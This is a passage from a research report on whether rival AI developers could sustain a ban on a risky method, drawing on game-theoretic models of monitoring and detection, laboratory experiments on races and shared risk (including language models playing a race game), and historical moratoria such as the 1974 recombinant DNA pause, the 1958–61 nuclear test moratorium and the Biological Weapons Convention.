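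Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to embedded evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Disclosure to such evaluators would count as external monitoring.

### Sharing other technology with a laggard

A developer that is behind may need something in return for its restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the race. In the model, two states build up knowledge of basic AI, and the first to cross an unknown threshold gains a lasting advantage. Research costs money and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states.

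Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does research, both go back to what they would do without the pact. The leader is certain to reach the threshold first, the laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

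Whether both developers agree depends on the size of the gap between them. In one example, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At a gap of two, both keep the pact. At three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share. Stafford and Trager find that cooperation can require high stakes. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad, the two don't cooperate at any gap, because the leader has less to fear from a race.

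Paying the laggard in cash to stop research can fail where sharing technology works. Once the laggard stops, the gap widens until the leader can end the payments without fear of being overtaken. The laggard foresees this and races while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too, so the deal never starts. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race.

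The pact can survive some secrecy. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, but using the results extensively would reveal them, and an accident would expose it. The laggard still prefers to comply for some parameter values, for instance when the threshold is far off or accidents do a lot of harm. In another extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one piece of knowledge at fixed intervals. A leader that has been unlucky in its research may run out of knowledge to share and appear to be cheating. The pact then breaks down even though nobody cheated, much as a fall in demand sets off a price war in a cartel. Stafford and Trager's draft is preliminary, and many of its results come from computing particular cases.

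Only the laggard holds back in this pact, which cuts the number of developers using the method from two to one. That would help if the danger grows with each developer that uses the method, but it would do little if the method does its full harm as soon as one developer adopts it.

### When only monitoring can deter

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a bleaker result for a pause between two countries. Without monitoring, each country does better by secretly advancing, regardless of what the other does, so both advance. This is because Gan models a single round of decisions, in which a country that advances without being caught in time keeps its gain and nobody can punish it later. The result therefore does not contradict the models in which rivals meet again.

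Monitoring works in Gan's game by catching a secret advance while the other country still has time to respond. Call this time the response window, w, measured in months. If monitors would uncover an advance at an average rate of m times a month, compliance pays when

m ≥ ln[(T − P)/(R − P)]/w.

In Gan's example, R is 2.5, T is 3.2, P is 1 and the window is 12 months. The required rate is about 0.032 a month, which gives a 32 percent chance of catching an advance in time. That chance equals (T − R)/(T − P), which is the minimum probability of discovery in Gan's game. The same ratio governs reversion in the repeated game, where it is the minimum weight that a cheat must give to the period after discovery.

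Each country must also think the monitoring is worth its cost. At the cost Gan assumes, neither would pay for monitoring that produces more than about 0.056 findings a month, so the response window must be at least 6.9 months. The countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme launched later catches up faster. This shrinks the window from 12 months at the start to 5.7 after two years, and the agreement becomes unsustainable after month 18.9. Halving the monitoring cost extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts.

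Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower that starts six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the assumed cost. Leading AI companies are closer to this case than to Gan's main example.

The deterrent can also fail if a race is too dangerous. When Gan uses the risks from the scenario behind the model, in which a race between the two countries has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join the race. The rival then has nothing to fear from being caught, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The leader's threat to race becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, when a race is survivable enough.

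### The running example over time

Suppose the two developers in the running example have agreed on a ban, and a secret test has shown developer A that the method works. Each period is a quarter, and q is the chance that the method also works for B. A gets 0 a quarter under the ban and 7 a quarter if it alone uses the method. After reversion, A expects 7 − 11q a quarter, as it would without a rule.

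Reversion cannot deter A, however fast B finds out, unless this payoff is below 0, which requires q to exceed 7/11, or about 64 percent. Above that, A keeps the ban if δ^L ≥ 7/(11q). At a discount factor of 0.9, this gives the following limits:

| Chance that the method also works for B | A's payoff per quarter after reversion | Longest detection lag that deters A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | None |
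| 70% | −0.7 | Less than one quarter |
| 80% | −1.8 | Two quarters |
| 90% | −2.9 | Three quarters |
| 100% | −4 | Four quarters |

These limits on the lag depend on how patient the developers are. At a q of 90 percent, a discount factor of 0.95 would allow a lag of six quarters, while a factor of 0.8 would allow only one. The lag runs from when the breach starts to benefit the developer that commits it until reversion starts to hurt that developer, so it includes the time B needs to build its own system with the method. If the limit is three quarters and B needs two of them to build the system, it has one quarter left to discover the breach.

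B may also fail to discover a breach. With q at 90 percent and a discount factor of 0.9, B must have at least a 27 percent chance of discovering one in each quarter if it never raises a false alarm. If B wrongly suspects an honest rival in 5 percent of quarters, and any alarm ends the ban for good, the required chance rises to 44 percent.

The ban looks much stronger before anyone has tested the method. A then expects to gain only 1 a quarter by using the method alone and to lose 6 a quarter after reversion, so the ban would deter it even with a lag of 18 quarters. This figure is too high, because much of the ban's strength depends on developers not knowing whether the method works, and a developer that used it would soon find out.

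A limited search found no published model of restraint in which developers do not yet know their payoffs, learn about them in private, and can use a method without rivals seeing. Several models have some of these features. Emery-Xu and colleagues study a single race with unknown and private capabilities, but it has no later rounds for punishment. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to reduce its risks, which concerns the technology's danger more than whether it works. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* comes closest, but its companies take a single irreversible step, so they cannot return to restraint or punish a breach.

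A combined model would also have to account for what a breach reveals about the method. If B catches A using it, B learns that the method worked for A and, if their chances of success are linked, that it will probably work for B too. B then has a reason to adopt the method besides punishing A. This makes reversion more credible but makes the ban harder to restore after a breach.

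## Laboratory experiments on races and shared risk

Most of the models above assume that players work out their best choice and expect everyone else to do the same. Experimenters have tested simplified versions of some of these models on volunteers, whose pay depends on their own and the other players' choices. The results often differ from the predictions. In one experiment, a short exchange of messages almost eliminated an arms race that, in theory, was certain if the players could not communicate.

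### A race in which unsafe work is faster

The experiment closest to a contest between AI developers is based on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Companies in the model race through a fixed number of development steps towards a large prize. An unsafe company works s times as fast as a safe one and saves the cost of precautions, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings.

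If the prize is worth far more than anything the companies earn along the way, the comparison depends on speed and risk. Two unsafe companies work s times as fast as two safe ones, but each loses its winnings with probability p. Both would therefore do better to be safe if p exceeds 1 − 1/s. However, companies in the model copy whichever behaviour earns more, and safe behaviour spreads only if p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When p is between them, the companies end up unsafe although they would all do better if everyone were safe.

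Retaliation does not help in such a short race, because a company that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move falls behind an unsafe rival in the first round and never catches up. In long races, where the earnings along the way outweigh the prize, safe strategies usually prevail. Han and colleagues report that their results also hold when a setback harms every company in the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the model into a game for pairs of people recruited online. Of 471 recruits, 340 completed it. In each round, both players choose safe or unsafe work simultaneously, then see each other's choice. Safe work moves a player forward 1 step, while unsafe work moves them 1.5 steps and earns more each round. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round has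 a 20 percent chance of being the last, so players can't plan to switch to unsafe work in a known final round.

The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, but may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The loser does not face this risk. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe work, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

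Consider first a player who must be either always safe or always unsafe. Two players who are always safe average 59 units each. Before allowing for setbacks, two who are always unsafe average 68 each, and an unsafe player facing a safe one averages 121.6. The safe player in that pair gets only 5.4. The maximum risk then determines which game they are playing:

| Maximum risk | Game between the two plans | Level tested | Unsafe choices after round 1 |
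|---|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | Deadlock | 10% | 64% |
| 13% to 51.5% | Prisoner's dilemma | None | – |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Stag hunt | 60% | 56% |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Stag hunt | 90% | 56% |
| Above 92.1% | Restraint is dominant | None | – |

These two plans do not form a prisoner's dilemma, in which companies would support a rule but break it, at any level of maximum risk tested. They form a stag hunt at 60 and 90 percent. At 60 percent, a player choosing between the plans should be safe only if it puts the chance that its rival will be safe at 68 percent or more. At 90 percent, the threshold falls to 3 percent. Surprisingly, participants chose unsafe work equally often at both levels.

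Real players can also mix safe and unsafe rounds. A single unsafe round beats a rival that is always safe, and in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, it carries a setback risk of less than 7 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two plans that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With all four plans available, always playing safe is never an equilibrium at the risk levels tested. Both players end up unsafe at 10 and 60 percent, while at 90 percent the only equilibrium is for both to start safe and copy each other. This analysis predicts a steep fall in unsafe choices between 60 and 90 percent, but there was no such fall in the experiment.

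Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered the hypotheses that people would act more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict their behaviour. The data supported neither. The researchers later added the 10 percent level, and people chose unsafe work more often there. But 69 percent of that group were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two groups, and the difference in unsafe choices is not statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, sex, age and risk appetite.

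The paper's main conclusions come from patterns that the researchers looked for after the experiment. The clearest is imitation, as the odds that a player chose unsafe work were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. Part of this link may come from pairs in which both players were unsafe throughout. In the preregistered analysis, which accounts for differences between pairs in their general level of unsafe play, the link is less than half as strong and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

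The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, being ahead significantly reduced unsafe choices only when both players had been safe in the previous round, and then only barely (p = 0.048). For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that being ahead increased unsafe choices.

The experiment also leaves out much of the problem AI developers face. Participants knew the payoffs and the risk exactly, and they could not talk or agree on a rule. A setback hurt only the winner, so nobody faced a risk created by a rival. Participants saw every unsafe choice as soon as the round ended, which made imitation easier than it would be with a method rivals cannot see.

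### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* compares these participants with seven language models playing the same race. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe work 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

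Each model also behaved more uniformly than people. When the researchers sorted all the sequences of moves by similarity, they found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three mostly safe ones. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe work when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, while people's choices changed much less with the risk. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, but it hardly helped to predict GPT-5-nano's choices.

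In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Both models chose unsafe work less often with five players than with four, so more competitors did not always mean less safety. The earnings per round also changed with the number of players, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of competition.

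These results are weak evidence about companies because the models' choices depended so much on wording. The researchers sometimes added a one-sentence description of the company's executive, choosing from six that ranged from cautious to bold. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A real company's appetite for risk comes from its owners, staff and finances, so an experimenter couldn't change it by adding a sentence.

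It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers gave a comprehension test to another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent. Retelling the same game as a different story changed the model's rate of unsafe choices by up to 34 points. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the game better, but they were not given the test.

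### Players who doubt each other's payoffs

In the race experiment, both players knew what the other stood to gain. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested a game without that knowledge, Baliga and Sjöström's arms race game, on 160 participants at the University of Birmingham. Each played once with an anonymous partner and knew only their own type. Ten percent did better by arming whatever the partner did. Another 40 percent did better by arming if there was even a small chance that the partner would. The remaining 50 percent, the peaceful type, did better by not arming unless the partner was fairly likely to arm. The instructions called the two choices X and Y and did not mention weapons.

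In half of the sessions, partners could exchange free-form messages before choosing whether to arm. Khan also varied the cost of arming. In half of the sessions, arming was slightly cheaper for the peaceful type, so that in theory fear would spread until everyone armed. The table shows how many of the 40 participants in each treatment armed.

| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Arming costs the peaceful type more, so it can hold back in equilibrium | 22 | 3 |
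| Arming costs the peaceful type less, so theory predicts that all arm | 26 | 3 |

Without messages, fear spread much less than the theory predicts. In the version where everyone should have armed, 14 of the 40 held back, and the difference between 22 and 26 is not statistically significant (p = 0.36). Khan suggests that participants did not follow the long chain of reasoning through which fear spreads. The small incentives may also explain this. A peaceful player who expected the other two types to arm and their own type to hold back would have gained less than 10 pence by arming.

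Messages reduced arming to 3 of 40 participants in both versions, a larger effect than self-interest can explain. According to the instructions, 10 percent of participants, or four in each treatment, gained by arming whatever their partner did, so at least one of these four must have held back in each treatment with messages. In Baliga and Sjöström's theory, talk works through a code of "hawk" and "dove" messages that leaves some players free to deceive. Khan's participants could write whatever they liked, including promises, and some people will keep a promise even when they would gain by breaking it.

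Holding back cost participants little. Those of the most aggressive type earned only £1 more by arming against an unarmed partner than by holding back. The game also had only one round, so participants could not learn from experience that holding back cost them money. Khan's result shows that talk can reduce suspicion when there is little to gain from lying, but not that AI companies would resist a large gain.

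Khan also tested Baliga and Sjöström's later model, in which an outsider provokes a conflict. Participants armed more often in some treatments with an outsider's recommendation, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Khan suggests that this may be because participants ignored the recommendations.

In an experiment by Charness (2000), which Khan reviews, players coordinated well when the sender wrote a message before choosing an action, but behaved differently when the sender chose first. A developer's promise not to use a method may therefore be less convincing if rivals suspect that the developer has already decided whether to use it.

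McDaniel (2011) tested a situation closer to that of a developer with a secret test result. Pairs played either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and only one player in each pair knew which. In some versions, the informed player could send a nonbinding message. These messages helped the informed players only when the stag hunt carried little risk.

### Groups facing a shared catastrophe

Climate researchers have studied shared danger in experiments where each member of a group decides how much of their own money to put toward preventing a catastrophe. If the contributions do not reach a threshold, everyone loses money. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, note that earlier research found that groups cooperate just as well when they are unsure how much damage the catastrophe would do, but that cooperation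 collapses when they are unsure where the threshold lies.

To see why, suppose that each unit contributed costs the giver 1 and a catastrophe would cost every player 15. If the group knows the threshold and its contributions exactly meet it, a player who withholds one unit saves 1 but loses 15. If the damage is instead equally likely to be 10 or 20, the average loss is still 15, so a risk-neutral player would still contribute.

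Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range 100 units wide, and the group has contributed enough to reach the top of the range. A player who withholds one unit saves 1 but raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and so loses 0.15 on average. Every player therefore has a reason to withhold, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, that changes when the range is narrower than 15 units. If it were 10 units wide, a player who withheld one unit would lose 1.5 on average, and players who trusted one another would contribute.

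Barrett and Dannenberg tested experimentally whether behaviour changes at such a line. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarises the wider set of threshold experiments. Groups that know the threshold can coordinate well enough to avoid catastrophe, but when the threshold is uncertain, catastrophe is almost guaranteed. People still contribute more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

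In several of these experiments, players proposed a target for the group, then pledged an amount, then decided what to contribute. When they knew the threshold, their contributions closely followed their proposals and pledges. When they did not know it, they pledged less than their own proposals implied and contributed less than they had pledged.

For a risky AI method, the threshold would be the amount of use that sets off a disaster. When the harm occurs only once, that threshold is known to be the first use. If developers knew that a threshold existed but not where it was, each could reasonably think that its own use was unlikely to set off the disaster. Research that narrowed the range of possible thresholds could then make a ban easier to keep, even if it did not change anyone's view of how bad a disaster would be.

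Participants in most of these experiments know how likely each possible threshold is, whereas developers would have to guess. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies find groups do worse when they do not know these odds, while others find no significant difference. People may also guess too optimistically. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that the less certain people are about the size of a shared resource, the more likely they are to overestimate it and take too much.

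Uncertainty about time has a different effect. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues varied what groups knew about the deadline for reaching a shared target (*Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, 2020). Uncertainty about the deadline encouraged people to respond in kind to one another's contributions, but it also polarised groups.

### Uncertainty about one's own gain

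Each of these experiments leaves players uncertain about something different:

| Experiment | Own gain from defecting | Rival's gain | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Known | Known | Known odds, borne only by the winner |
| Khan | Known | Private | No separate shared danger |
| Barrett and Dannenberg | Known | Known | Shared, with an uncertain threshold |

In these experiments, nobody had to accept or reject a common rule before learning whether they would gain by breaking it, though that case matters most for whether developers would support a rule early on. The experiments therefore cannot show whether ignorance makes agreement easier, as it does in Na and Shin's treaty model, or blocks it, as in Fernandez and Rodrik's model of reform.

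Experiments with random rewards come somewhat closer. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* describes several in which chance events, such as extreme weather, change how much a shared resource produces. Nearly all of these experiments found less cooperation. But an event that makes a resource more or less productive differs from a test that divides players into winners and losers.

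In an experiment based on the running example, pairs of participants would vote on a ban on a risky method, which would take effect only if both agreed. Some pairs would vote before learning anything about the method, and others after each participant had privately learned whether it worked for them. If participants cared only about their own average earnings, all the uninformed pairs would accept the ban, but only one in four of the informed pairs would.

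A second stage could test whether people keep the ban. In each of several rounds, players would choose whether to use the method, and they would learn of a breach only after a delay. Some pairs could exchange messages and others could not, which would show whether promises still reduce cheating when a breach stays hidden for a time. Raising the payments would show how much people would give up to keep their word.

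## Historical moratoria and arms control

Scientists and governments have sometimes accepted limits on dangerous activities with no outside body to check on them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for nearly three years, from 1958 to 1961. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no system for verifying compliance, and the Soviet Union violated it from the day it took effect. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different species, and as far as anyone knows they kept to the pause.

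| | Recombinant DNA pause | Nuclear test moratorium | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties knew of their own gain | The technique worked, but its value was unclear | Weapon designers knew what they wanted to learn | The US expected little, the Soviet Union a lot |
| What rivals could observe | Published results | Most explosions, but not all small underground ones | Very little |
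| Who checked | Nobody | Each side's intelligence services | Each side's intelligence services |
| How long restraint lasted | About 7 months | About 34 months | From 1969 in the US; the Soviet Union never complied |
| Why it ended | Scientists agreed on safety rules | The Soviet Union resumed testing | – |

### The recombinant DNA pause

The biochemist Paul Berg put off some of his own experiments before anyone proposed a common rule. He was working with DNA that included tumour genes from a virus, and a colleague, Robert Pollack, warned that such DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut. Berg stopped because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and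 others had inserted a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked and copied itself. Other biologists then asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and its president asked Berg for help.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an open letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Science* in July 1974, asked biologists everywhere to put off only two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

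The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that the work should go ahead under strict rules. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that matched each type of experiment to a level of protection. The most dangerous experiments needed airlocks and protective clothing, and some had to use bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists could amend the guidelines as they gained experience, and within a few years they had found the dangers to be minimal.

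The National Library of Medicine says that scientists universally observed the pause, and Russo, in *Another Asilomar?*, calls it "voluntary and widely accepted". No breach became known, but nobody inspected the laboratories, so one could have gone undetected.

The episode partly fits the argument that people agree more easily before they know who will gain. Biologists could not tell whose experiments would lead to important discoveries, or whether the dangers were real. But they knew that the technique worked, and Cohen and Boyer, who had the clearest lead, signed the letter anyway. In the running example, by contrast, a developer whose test has succeeded refuses a ban. One possible reason they signed is that a pause that stops everyone does the leaders little harm, since nobody can overtake them while it lasts.

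The biologists may have complied for several other reasons. The experiments endangered the people doing them first, so a scientist who took the danger seriously had reason to stop, as Berg had, regardless of what others did. Scientists also earn credit by publishing, and a paper reporting a forbidden experiment would have exposed its author. A biologist could have done the work in secret and published once the pause was over, but would have gained a head start of only a few months.

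Money and reputation mattered too. The National Library of Medicine says biologists later regulated themselves under the guidelines because they felt a professional obligation, were used to taking guidance from NIH committees, and knew the NIH could withhold funding from the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. The NIH had no such guidelines in 1974, but laboratories that depended on it had good reason not to ignore a request from the field's leaders. Legislators also proposed legal controls during the 1970s, and although none passed, a scandal could have improved their chances.

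The pause was also short, with a conference planned to decide what came next. Time calls it "only a stopgap". These explanations are enough to account for the result even if uncertainty about who would gain played no part. We can't tell from one episode how much each mattered. The episode is better evidence that competitors can hold back for a few months than that they can do so for years.

### The nuclear test moratorium

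On 31 October 1958 American, British and Soviet diplomats met in Geneva to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. The United States stopped testing on the understanding that the Soviet Union would stop too, although they had signed no treaty and admitted no inspectors. According to a contemporary account in Time, both sides stopped because the public was alarmed at fallout in the atmosphere.

The United States and the Soviet Union could each detect large explosions in the atmosphere alone, but small underground tests were harder to detect. In April 1961 American intelligence services assessed whether the Soviet Union was testing in secret, and in September they still considered it possible. Inspections could have helped settle the question, but the Soviet Union opposed them on its territory. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) attributes this opposition to Soviet fear that spies would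 discover how far the country had exaggerated its nuclear strength.

Unlike the biologists, weapon designers knew roughly what they would gain by resuming tests, and the gain grew while they waited. The Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) reproduces an American intelligence estimate from the week after the moratorium collapsed. It lists technical reasons for the Soviet Union to test, such as developing missile defences, trying out very large and very light bombs, and using less nuclear material in each weapon. Soviet forces may also have held untested weapons. A moratorium therefore becomes harder to keep if continued research produces more designs that need testing.

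The American commitment was also weakening. According to the list of records in the Office of the Historian's *August 1961*, President Kennedy approved raising the limit on "laboratory experiments" to one ton on 7 August, and the next day his staff asked for a standby plan to resume testing. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* says that weapons establishments had pushed hard for a resumption throughout. Britain seems to have been an exception. Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* finds from archives that the government was very reluctant to resume testing and that neither the military nor the atomic scientists lobbied strongly for it.

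On 31 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, although Time's *Nikita Khrushchev* (1961) reports that Khrushchev had promised for months not to resume first. Testing began the next day, and in October the Soviet Union set off a bomb that the Americans estimated at 50 megatons. According to the intelligence estimate, the Soviet Union decided in late July to resume testing but had been preparing its test sites for many months.

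Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. The United States did not begin its main series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. American leaders knew of the breach immediately, but the Soviet Union had prepared in advance, so the United States took over seven months to revert to atmospheric testing in response.

The Soviet Union gained data on new weapons, but according to the American estimate, the tests were very unlikely to change its military strength within the next few months, and the immediate gain was political. The Soviet Union was trying to force the West to accept a new status for West Berlin, and earlier displays of strength had not worked. Tests would frighten Western and neutral governments, some of which might then press the United States to make concessions. The Soviet Union also lost some of its reputation. Time reports that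 even cautious neutral leaders, who were meeting in Belgrade that week, criticized Moscow sharply.

The United States gained less than the Soviet Union from the Soviet breach of the moratorium, but its laboratories could now test new designs, as they had wanted to, while Moscow took the blame for ending the moratorium. Britain also let the United States use its Christmas Island site for atmospheric tests in return for permission to test underground in Nevada.

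Better detection would not have deterred this breach, because the Soviet Union announced its tests and wanted them to frighten people. The estimate suggests that in the spring Soviet leaders expected the United States to resume first, which would free them to follow. By 1961 they apparently preferred testing by both sides to testing by neither. In such a deadlock, the threat to resume testing in response does not deter a breach. The evidence for Soviet motives is indirect, however, because the Americans wrote the estimate as outsiders, within days and during a crisis.

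In 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where they had been unable to agree on verification. The National Security Archive notes that the treaty made underground tests routine and so helped the two superpowers keep developing weapons. Their competition moved to the tests that were harder to detect. AI developers could respond in the same way to a ban that covered only released products.

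### The Biological Weapons Convention

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced, without waiting for a treaty, that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence. American officials had concluded that the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that nuclear weapons already deterred the attacks that biological weapons might deter. Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* ordered an annual review of the remaining research, but the review was internal to the government. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

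Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two superpowers removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification from the British draft, although accounts differ on whether it included the verification provisions. Countries began signing the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

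At the end of 1971, as the treaty was taking shape, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the Soviet programme. It eventually included 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making biological agents, and together they could have produced thousands of tons within a year of being ordered to start. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems.

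Soviet leaders valued biological weapons more than American leaders did. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the Soviet programme's expansion to geopolitical worries, the way the Soviet Union chose its weapons, and the ambitions of its scientists. Soviet biology lagged behind Western biology, and biologists who wanted to bring in genetic engineering gained support by stressing its military uses. The new Soviet programme was therefore attractive because of the same recombinant methods that made Western biologists pause in 1974. Yet the Soviet stockpile in 1990 consisted of unmodified strains, so the gain from those methods had been uncertain in the Soviet Union too.

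Suspicion may also have played a part. From 1965, American agencies fed the Soviet Union false information about US chemical and biological weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent reported that the United States was continuing a secret programme. Officials in Washington stopped the operation in 1971 when they found out about it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says this may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the United States was cheating. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) links that belief to the growth of Soviet anthrax production.

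Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that the false reports did not affect the decision to violate the convention. They might have affected how much anthrax the Soviet Union made. The programme dates from 1928, when no other country had one, so fear of a rival's programme cannot explain how it began. Zilinskas notes that the contemporary documents remain secret and that most of what outsiders know comes from scientists who had no access to top-level decisions.

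Western governments had suspicions earlier, but they did not get an insider's account until the director of a major Soviet facility defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect. At the discount factor of 0.9 a quarter used in earlier examples, a punishment delayed that long has 0.2 percent of its full weight. Even at 0.99, it has only 56 percent.

Discovery did not lead to reversion either. British and American officials pressed the Soviet government to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew of it. In 1992 his successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it and promised to end it. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories, but the talks on access stopped in 1996, and three of the laboratories had still not been opened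 in 2014. Outsiders do not know whether or when the programme ended.

In this case, the United States had given up weapons it did not want. It would have gained nothing by taking them up again, so a threat to do so would have convinced nobody. This is a simpler explanation than the one given by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a critic of arms control, which sees a general pattern of Washington avoiding confrontation with violators to protect the negotiating process. Similarly, a developer that forgoes a method because it expects no profit from it can't deter rivals who expect more.

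### Why states refuse inspection

States hardly ever let inspectors in to check for secret cheating on arms agreements, though this would save both sides the cost of an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspection can reveal a state's weaknesses as well as whether it is complying. A rival that learns of those weaknesses may then do better by attacking or building up its own arms.

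In their model, state B can try to acquire new weapons, and state A can respond with war or an arms race. The two can instead agree that B will stay unarmed and A will give B a better share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to allow monitoring. If it refuses, A must rely on its own spies and satellites.

An invented example shows when such a deal can hold. Suppose peace is worth 50 to the two states together, while a conflict would leave A with 30 and B with 10. B would get 40 once it had new weapons. Each attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 1 and succeeds 10 percent of the time, and B values the next period's payoffs at 98 percent of today's. B's expected gain from a secret attempt is then 0.98 × 0.1 × 30 − 1 = 1.94, compared with what it would get after the deal collapsed.

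Peace is worth 10 more than conflict to the two states together, so A can offer B at most 10 as a reward for complying. B loses this reward if A catches it arming, or if it succeeds in arming, because everyone then learns of the new weapons. For the deal to hold, A must have at least an 11 percent chance of catching an unsuccessful attempt. If attempts succeed 20 percent of the time, the required chance rises to 37 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum chance the transparency requirement. If A's own intelligence gathering meets it, the two states can make a deal without inspectors.

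If not, B must accept inspections, and the deal must also meet a security requirement. Some level of inspection must reveal enough to deter B from cheating without revealing enough to tempt A into conflict. In the original example, inspections make a deal impossible if what they reveal would raise A's payoff from conflict from 30 to more than about 38. Coe and Vaynman show that without this tradeoff between transparency and security, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. In their appendix, they find similar results when both states can arm.

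Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that had hidden the weapons and also organised his personal protection. American leaders took his refusals as proof that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

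Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and spies could easily see them under construction. Military aircraft were made in factories much like those for civilian aircraft, so limiting them would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which would have weakened French confidence in Britain's promise to help against Germany.

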